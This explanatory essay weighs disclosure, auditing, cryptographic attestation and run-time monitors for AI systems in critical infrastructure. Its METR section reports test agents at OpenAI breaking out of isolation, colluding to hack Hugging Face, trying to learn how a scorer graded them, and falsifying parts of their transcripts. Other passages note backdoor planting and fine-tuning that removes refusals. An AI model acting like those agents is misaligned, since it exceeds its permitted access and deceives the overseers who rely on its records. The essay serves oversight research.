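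Developers are also less able to see how a model is used once they release its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks and fingerprints, hidden signals that can help trace a model's outputs or modified copies to their source. These signals are harder to preserve when other people control the weights. Developers can also monitor publicly hosted copies, or use misuse of their closed models to infer how their open ones may be misused, but neither method covers private use.

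A vendor that is unsure whether to publish its model's weights has a reason to wait, because publication cannot be reversed. If it keeps the weights private this year, it can still publish them next year. In the meantime, it loses whatever outside researchers would have found. That loss could be large for a popular language model and is probably small for a voltage controller at one substation.

The argument for restricting disclosure is stronger for model weights than for descriptions of software flaws. A description is of little use to attackers once every customer has installed the fix. Published weights remain useful to them as long as any plant runs that model or a closely related one, and plants replace equipment slowly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every check before release is more important because a release cannot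 be undone. Zingg and colleagues add that developers should assume during those checks that attackers will tamper with the model.

Infrastructure also attracts attackers with the patience to study a published model. On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. SecurityWeek reports that reconnaissance had begun as early as March. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that analysts linked the attacks to a group with ties to Russia, and that they failed to disrupt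 power generation or distribution.

Every targeted facility had the same make of network device exposed to the internet with its default password, so the attackers could repeat one method from site to site. Swire's model predicts this danger for identical systems, although here the weakness was in ordinary network equipment, not AI. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant through a private mobile-network connection. Investigators had not seen attackers use that route before, which suggests that a capable group does not need published instructions.

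The threat from state attackers justifies restricting disclosure only up to a point. Swire warns that a defender at war should assume the enemy knows every flaw the defender knows. A state may also be able to steal weights that a vendor refuses to publish, but theft takes time and may alert the vendor, whereas downloading published weights is easy and attracts no attention. Secrecy probably does more to stop less capable attackers, who could not obtain the weights on their own.

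### What secrecy hides from the operator

The main objection to restricting disclosure is that it also hides flaws from the people who depend on the system. This happened with TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995 used by police forces, emergency services, and operators who remotely control pipelines, transport systems, and electric and water utilities. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels explain in *All cops are broadcasting* that TETRA's secret ciphers kept independent researchers from assessing it.

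The three researchers, from the company Midnight Blue, eventually worked out the ciphers by taking equipment apart. One cipher, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key, but a hidden step shortened it so much that an ordinary computer could find it within minutes. Some governments may have known about this weakness for years. Computer Weekly describes a leaked American diplomatic message from 2006 in which an Italian company reportedly said that the key had fewer than 40 bits, which would have left an attacker at most about 10¹² keys to search instead of 10²⁴. Meanwhile, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, users around the world had assumed for 25 years that the system was secure.

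In 2023, ETSI, the standards body responsible for TETRA radio, announced that it would publish TETRA's ciphers, which had been secret for nearly three decades. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that researchers have since found more weaknesses.

Supporters of restriction can reply that TETRA is a poor test of their view. Networks in more than 100 countries use it, so Swire's model would have predicted that secrecy would fail. A secret about one substation's controller is far easier to keep. They can also say that ETSI should have told only its customers about the shorter key. But with so many customers, the news would probably have leaked, and customers could not have checked a private assurance. Outside researchers had to overcome the secrecy to find the weakness and make it public.

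Swire's economic argument suggests that suppliers will often keep too much secret if they can choose what to disclose. A monopoly can hide weak security without losing many customers, and a government agency has no customers to lose. For the same reason, he criticised a proposed American law that would have exempted information about critical infrastructure from public-records requests. Companies could have decided for themselves which information qualified and escaped liability for what they submitted, which would have reduced their incentive to fix any weaknesses it revealed.

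This objection does not require a vendor to publish its weights. Just as a utility that bought TETRA radios for its remote controls needed to know the real key length, one that buys an AI controller needs to know its failure conditions and test results. The vendor can disclose these in confidence, but the utility will not learn about flaws the vendor missed or left out unless someone independent has also examined the controller.

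## The case for graded access and for proofs that reveal little

Supporters of graded access want disclosure to differ by audience. Under their approach, an independent auditor could examine an AI controller's weights and training records, and question the people who built it, without the vendor making any of this public. They add that hardware and cryptography can establish some facts about a model without revealing its weights to anyone outside the vendor.

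*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading confidential accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on. The proposed audits would cover the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, so they would reach a utility mainly through the language models it buys. A small firm that sells pump monitors would need a cheaper way to justify trust in its products.

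### What each grade of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several grades of access. One of these, "outside-the-box" access, gives an auditor documents, data and help from staff, and can be combined with any of the others.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try transfer attacks |
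| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Guide attacks by those probabilities and estimate more precisely how often the model misbehaves |
| White-box | Weights, internal states and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate the most damaging inputs, disturb internal states directly, look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results, staff | Trace flaws to their source and design tests that the developer did not run |

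Suppose an auditor examines the pump monitor with twenty sensors and can only query it. If the vendor has put a filter in front of the model, the auditor cannot tell whether the filter or the model rejected a false reading, or what would happen if an attacker got past the filter. A vendor that knows the test readings could also correct the monitor's answers to them without fixing the flaw. An auditor who has the weights can study the filter and the model separately and calculate the worst change to each reading. The training records might also show that the monitor was never trained on data from a frozen pipe.

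Fine-tuning matters more for language models because a little further training can undo their refusals. An auditor who can fine-tune the model therefore learns what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Google argued against deeper access in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper, makes a more moderate case for queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because queries work on every kind of model, show how the actual system behaves and carry less risk of a leak. Both positions can be right, since queries may be necessary without being enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether deeper access also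 uncovers deliberately hidden flaws.

An auditor also needs information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A week of white-box access may therefore be less useful than the term suggests.

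Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, and white-box access with comprehensive information for large jumps in capability or decisions that depend on the result. By similar reasoning, a utility might accept a few days of queries when a vendor updates a maintenance model, but insist on white-box access before a new model opens valves.

Deeper access makes leaks more likely. Even the probabilities that a grey-box auditor sees can help someone work out a model's internal dimensions. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

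- The auditor can write tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer's server, which runs them on the real one. The weights never leave the server.
- The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way.
- Contracts can impose confidentiality and penalties, as they do in financial auditing.

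Remote testing is still hard to design because some harmless-looking results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks querying one system and take most of the company's statements at face value. They can find glaring faults but not deliberate concealment. A second-level audit takes months. Auditors see some of the system's internals, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level adds white-box access and years of continuous monitoring. The fourth should withstand determined deception and give the kind of assurance an arms-control treaty requires.

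They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at either of the top two. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

Audit findings also go out of date. A company can change a system's behaviour without changing its weights by adding a tool, loosening a filter or connecting a new source of data. A utility also changes the system's behaviour whenever it replaces a sensor or moves an alarm threshold, so an audit of the vendor's model may not describe the system in the plant. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

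### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Two researchers from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with unusually broad access for outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access.

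The investigators read records from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer would mark their work. Queries to a public model could not have established any of this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

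The investigators could also partly check what OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, then provided a broader set after the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both the board messages and the transcripts, but to hide an agent it would have had to alter both consistently.

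Other limits were harder to overcome. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR had earlier called for independent investigations that also look for root causes and, The Decoder reports, acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misrepresented some of what they read. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts.

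OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers cannot check this themselves.

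The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can establish basic facts about an incident in a few days if the company cooperates, but much weaker evidence about the company's safety in general. A utility that wants a similar inquiry after a control failure could require its vendor to keep the logs and a working copy of the failed version, and to let investigators use both.

### Coordinated disclosure of flaws

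Access can also change over time. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the developer, who confirms it and prepares a fix. The two agree on a date when the researcher may publish, often about 90 days after the report. Users then receive the fix and the explanation at about the same time. Without a deadline, the developer could delay publication forever and would have little reason to hurry.

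The procedure needs changes for AI because a language model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, while a software flaw usually produces the same result every time. A useful report therefore includes the model's version and settings, the inputs, and how many attempts succeeded.

It is also less clear who should receive the report. A control-room assistant may combine a base model from one company, a vendor's adaptation and a utility's own data. Attacks can transfer between models, so a researcher may also need to warn developers whose products they have never tested. Every extra recipient makes an early leak more likely. Yet operators should probably hear before the public does, even when no fix exists, because they can switch the model off or put a person in charge of the process it controls.

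Terms of service create legal risk for researchers, so Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect researchers and auditors from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established practice. They also expect companies to be able to correct factual errors, and sometimes repair faults, before an auditor publishes.

### Attestation by hardware

An auditor who has tested one version of a model cannot directly tell whether the vendor runs the same version for its customers. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code and data it ran, can help. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. Phones already use such areas to protect fingerprint data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the main steps,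 which would work as follows in an audit.

1. The machine loads the test program, the weights and the test data into the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a hash of what it loads. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, since changing even one weight would produce a different one.
3. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for that key.
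4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program, model and data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor load their material into a protected computing area, run the test there and publish the signed result in a public registry. Users could then check that they are using the model that passed. A prototype with Meta's Llama-3.1 cost 2.2 times as much to run as ordinary processing on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, and 21.7 times as much as ordinary processing on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models.

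GPUs with their own protected areas add much less overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for running a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. For models of these sizes, overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection to attesting which model produced an answer.

Attesting how a developer trained a large model is harder because the work is spread over hundreds or thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier finding that protected areas on GPUs could not yet span several chips, although NVIDIA had indicated that later products would allow it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a signed statement from a single chip may give an auditor too little information. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown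 attested training to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning. Practical trials of protected evaluation have also been modest. Brundage and colleagues mention one by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined that so far covers only small systems outside production.

Users of attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer, the design of the protected area and anyone who can physically reach the machine. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, engineers design these areas to withstand hostile software, not physical tampering. This is a problem in an audit, because the company being audited often owns the building that houses the machine. A chip in an unattended pumping station is even more exposed to tampering.

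### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to test results for language models.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's architecture and on a measure of performance, and the auditor sets a range of acceptable scores.
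2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a sealed envelope, it fixes the weights without showing them.
3. Only now does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, reports the score and calculates a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof, and whether the score is in the range.

If θ stands for the weights, S for the test texts, f for the model's computation and L for the measure, the developer proves that

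v = L(f(θ, S)),

where v is the reported score. The order of the steps matters. A developer that saw the texts before committing could train the model to do well on them.

The auditor can check the computation without repeating it. The developer represents each table of numbers in the computation as a polynomial, and the auditor checks the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points, so if the auditor picks from p points, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. A similar bound holds for the polynomials in many variables that real systems use. Since p is enormous, cheating almost never works. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their smaller models, so a cheating developer's chance of success is roughly 1 in 10³⁸.

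They report that one proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on a single GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check any of these proofs in under half a second. The commitment adds about two minutes per billion weights, but the developer needs to make it only once for each version.

The researchers calculated those figures by timing the separate operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results, without producing a complete proof for a real model of 13 billion weights. Each figure covers one text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. At the same rate, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours for the largest model. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may not behave exactly like the version in use.

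The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not the developer or its hardware. Everyone else must trust the auditor to choose a sensible test. A customer must also confirm that the model it uses is the one that was audited. Liang and colleagues describe other systems that can prove this for individual answers.

Proving how a developer trained a model takes far more computation, since every training step adds to the proof. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with about 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *ZKPROV* (2025) attempts the narrower task of proving that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. With a fine-tuned model of 8 billion weights and one dataset, the proof took 0.84 seconds, but the computation needed grows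 exponentially with the number of datasets. A utility might use such a proof to confirm that its vendor used the approved plant records, but would not learn whether those records were clean.

### Re-running the training

An auditor can repeat the training instead of asking for a proof. The developer records the code, the data, the order in which the data was used, and the random choices made during training, and saves intermediate versions of the model. The auditor then runs the same process and compares the results.

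The main technical difficulty is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Chips that work in parallel add numbers in varying orders, and over millions of steps the differences can grow and produce different weights.

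In proof-of-learning, the auditor re-runs selected stretches of the training, starting each from a saved version of the model, and checks that the result approximately matches the next saved version. This tolerance leaves some room for forgery, and Zingg and colleagues consider the method's guarantees insufficient.

Another weakness is that sampling can miss small amounts of cheating, and a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. If an auditor checks 100 of 10,000 stretches at random, a developer that cheated in 100 of the 10,000 will be caught almost two times in three, but a developer that cheated in only one has a 99 per cent chance of escaping.

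Verifiable training controls the rounding so that an honest re-run matches the original. According to Zingg and colleagues, it has worked for models with about 1 billion weights, but it is not yet efficient enough for the largest ones, and the auditor needs a lot of computing power. The auditor must usually see the training data too, so the developer has to trust the auditor with it, and the public has to trust the auditor's report. None of this is a serious obstacle for a model as small as the pump monitor.

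### What a valid proof leaves open

Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable training prove that a stated computation took place, but not that its result is safe. A malicious vendor could plant a backdoor in the training data, train the model honestly on that data, and obtain a valid proof of training for a backdoored model.

Test scores have the same limit, because a proved score covers only the readings in the test, and an attacker will supply one outside it. A chip's signature also cannot show that a sensor's reading was accurate before it reached the chip. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

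These methods are therefore only as informative as the computation they certify. If a protected chip runs a weak test, outsiders can trust that the result was reported accurately, but the test is still weak. They can rely on the guarantee from a formal verification program run on the chip, within its stated limits, without seeing the weights. For a utility, the most immediate benefit is probably confirmation that the model in its control room is the one the auditor examined.

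### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Critics of graded access object that it replaces trust in the developer with trust in a small group of auditors. Few people have the necessary skills, and those who do may depend on the companies they examine for money, access or future jobs. A company could also choose a lenient auditor, which it cannot do when anyone can inspect the system.

METR's investigation shows how investigators can depend on AI companies without being paid by them. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and it acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this influenced their judgement while they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions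 and deserve credit for their candour, but investigators with a legal right of entry, such as those who examine air crashes, would have had less reason to worry.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit, and several auditors would work on the same case. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers can judge how much to rely on an audit.

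Most of these safeguards are still proposals, and the argument for them relies on experience in other industries. Cryptography removes some of the need for trust, because anyone with a copy of a zero-knowledge proof can check it. A captured auditor could still choose an easy test, so the public would need to see the test as well as the score.

Cost may be the larger problem for infrastructure. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe could cost more than a small waterworks spends on the model. Utilities that buy the same product could share the cost of one audit, but the operator of a model trained for a single site would have no one to share it with. That operator would have to settle for a narrower examination, perhaps by an engineer who retrains the model and reads its records.

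## The case for limiting what an unverified system may do

An operator that cannot afford a thorough audit of an AI system can still limit what the system can do. Supporters think a system should control a physical process only to the extent that somebody has verified its behaviour, however much the vendor has disclosed. On this view, an unverified model should get no more control over a valve if its weights are public than if they are secret. Safety engineers, advocates of readable models and advocates of mathematical guarantees have each argued for a version of this position, though they disagree about what verification requires.

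### Run-time assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers in commercial aviation must show that an aircraft stays within strict safety limits under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can show this by flying the aircraft and counting failures. Engineers can analyse a simple controller mathematically, but a neural network is often too complex for that.

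Run-time assurance avoids the problem by checking the controller's commands during operation and overriding dangerous ones. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, does this with three components:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be an AI system or a person.
- The fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor switches to the fallback while recovery is still possible.

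*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule for one time step. Let *x* be the present state of the plant, u the main controller's command and b the fallback's command. The monitor predicts the state φ(x, u) that the plant would reach if it obeyed u. The plant then receives

u if φ(x, u) ∈ S, and b otherwise,

where S is the set of safe states.

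A state can be allowed without being safe in this sense. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. S therefore contains only states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on.

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows at 10 m. The level rises by at most 0.5 m a minute, a monitor checks it every minute, and the valve takes 2 minutes to close. The monitor must switch to a fallback, which closes the valve, whenever it finds the level above 8.5 m. In the worst case, one check finds exactly 8.5 m, so the monitor doesn't switch. The level is 9 m at the next check, when the monitor does switch, and it reaches 10 m just as the valve finishes closing.

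| Time | Event | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A check finds 8.5 m, so the AI keeps control | 8.5 m |
| 1 minute | The next check finds more than 8.5 m, and the valve starts to close | 9.0 m |
| 3 minutes | The valve is shut | 10.0 m |

The limit is the height of the tank minus the most the level can rise during one interval between checks and the closing time: 10 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 8.5 m. A careful engineer would set it a little lower, because with a limit of 8.5 m the water can just reach the rim. An engineer who forgot the interval between checks would set it at 9 m. A check that found the water at 8.9 m would then leave the AI in control, and the water could reach 10.4 m before the valve closed.

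This calculation does not involve the AI. Even if an attacker with the AI's weights prepared readings that made it hold the valve open, the tank would not overflow. The vendor could replace the model every week without invalidating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because verifying the monitor doesn't become harder as the main controller grows more complex. They still want operators to have some confidence in the main controller, and see run-time assurance as an addition to that confidence.

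The engineer needs to know how the plant behaves. If a storm makes the level rise by 0.8 m a minute, three minutes can add 2.4 m and the tank overflows. The proof also fails if someone falsifies the level sensor. If the sensor shows 6 m when the water is at 9.5 m, the monitor leaves the AI in control. Checks for implausible readings help, since a real level cannot drop by 3 m in a minute, but an attacker can get past them by shifting the reading slowly. A second sensor on a separate circuit would give better protection. Disclosing the 8.5 m limit does not weaken the proof, but an attacker who learns it will know to target the sensor.

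### Collision avoidance on the F-16

F-16 fighter jets have carried a run-time assurance system called Auto GCAS since 2014. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

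The designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Researchers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they defined a recovery as free of nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

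This is good evidence that a simple mechanism can safely override an unverified controller. But Auto GCAS was designed for a trained pilot, so it does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot keeps control. A waterworks that copied this rule would leave an unverified AI in charge whenever the monitor's sensor broke. Its monitor should switch to the fallback instead.

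*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces Simplex's advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a controller that is hard to verify. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and proof, because realistic systems with learned components cannot yet be completely verified.

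### Readable models

Some advocates of limits would restrict which kinds of model may make the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can understand. Such a model might use only a few rules, or satisfy an engineering constraint, such as a requirement that the predicted risk of overflow never fall as the water rises.

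Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or if it is too complicated for any human to understand. By this definition, a model that is too complicated to understand remains a black box even if its vendor publishes the weights.

Many companies instead add a second model that explains the first one's outputs. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, the operator could use it and discard the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the operator doesn't know which. An explanation may also omit important information. Some tools, for example, highlight the parts of an image that a model relied on. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighting on a picture looks almost the same whether the tool is explaining the label "husky"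 or the label "flute".

Complicated models also make it harder to use local knowledge. If engineers know that a contractor damaged a cable yesterday, they cannot easily tell whether a black box's estimate of the risk already accounts for the damage or, if not, how far to raise it. Mistakes in data entry are another problem. Rudin considers a system used in American courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype one per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

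Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as a cable's age or a pump's temperature. Her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included written repair tickets, new manhole inspections, and accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The researchers gained more by reading their models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, then trying again. Their most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

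Rudin argues that companies may not sell such models, even if they are equally good, because it is hard to charge for a few rules that anyone can copy. Courts kept buying proprietary models even though predictions from the system used in court were no more accurate than those from three rules involving age and past crimes.

Rudin's case is persuasive for maintenance and fault prediction, where an operator should at least ask to see a readable model tested on the same records. It is weaker for images and text. She accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can make such models partly readable without losing accuracy. She also concedes that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has not encountered one. Her paper predates today's language models, and a short list of rules could hardly replace a tool that reads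 outage requests written by hundreds of companies.

The advantage of readable rules is that an engineer can check them before giving them any authority. The rules can still be wrong, and they may also be easier for an attacker to exploit.

### Guarantees about effects on the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently capable or safety-critical systems be required to prove a quantitative safety claim, just as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict standards. Developers could meet this requirement without being able to interpret the AI itself.

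Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence, especially when people are trying to make the system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users found ways round its precautions within a day. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers learn how it behaves and drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the field to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had better theory.

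Their proposal has three components, and the water tank contains a simple version of each:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it states that the level rises by at most 0.5 m a minute and that the valve closes in two minutes.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the water must never rise above 10 m.
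- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the tank, a few lines of arithmetic are enough.

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

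(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A proof's guarantee can weaken considerably if a limit it assumes occasionally fails. Suppose the 0.5 m limit fails in one minute out of a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without an overflow. The true chance may be much higher, since a brief surge does no harm when the tank is half empty. To guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance, the engineer would need a limit that fails in no more than about one minute in 500 million.

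They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is right, but an explicit assumption can still be too inaccurate to rely on. If nobody can build an adequate model of a process, the argument supports keeping unverified AI away from that process, which may mean giving up a useful system.

People are especially hard to model. One solution is to specify a range of possible behaviour and prove that the system is safe for all of it. For example, the operator of a waterworks does not need to predict when households will run their taps if the proof covers every level of demand from zero to the capacity of the pipes.

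Engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers, so infrastructure is among the easier applications of this proposal. A control-room assistant that answers in ordinary language is a much harder one, because nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice and whether an answer causes harm depends on what the staff do with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, and much of what it proposes for such general systems is still a research programme.

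Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be readable, if possible, because somebody has to judge whether it is correct. Rudin wants the same of the model that makes the decision. In the tank example, a readable world model is enough to prevent an overflow, but an operator who wants to know why the AI keeps the tank half empty would still need a readable decision model.

### What a fallback costs

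The tank's monitor makes the top 1.5 m, or 15 per cent of the depth, almost useless to the AI. The utility may have paid for that space to store cheap water overnight. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the general problem that Simplex gives the main controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the fallback. A cautious proof therefore keeps the AI from using some of its ability.

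Better equipment can recover part of the loss. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, the limit rises to about 8.9 m. If the valve also closes in 30 seconds, the limit rises to almost 9.7 m. Jäger and colleagues instead give a mobile robot several verified fallbacks and choose among them according to the situation, which enlarges the region where the main controller may act. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

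Switching also causes problems. If the level hovers around 8.5 m, control may pass back and forth every minute and wear out the valve. Engineers can prevent this by leaving the fallback in control until the level has dropped to, say, 8 m, or until a person has looked at the problem. False alarms may do more harm, because staff who lose patience with a monitor can disconnect it. One pilot expected F-16 crews to do this after a single unnecessary pull-up.

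### Processes that cannot simply stop

A car can brake and stay where it is, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fallback can use a repeating path, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft, instead of a stopping point.

Much infrastructure, like the aeroplane, cannot safely be switched off. Generators on a power grid must match demand continuously, so shutting them all down would itself be a disaster. Even the water tank has this problem. If the fallback closes the inlet at 9 m and the town draws 0.1 m a minute, the tank is empty in 90 minutes. The proof that the tank will not overflow still holds, but the town has no water. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing vehicle monitors, which mainly prevent collisions and do not check whether the vehicle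 can still complete its journey.

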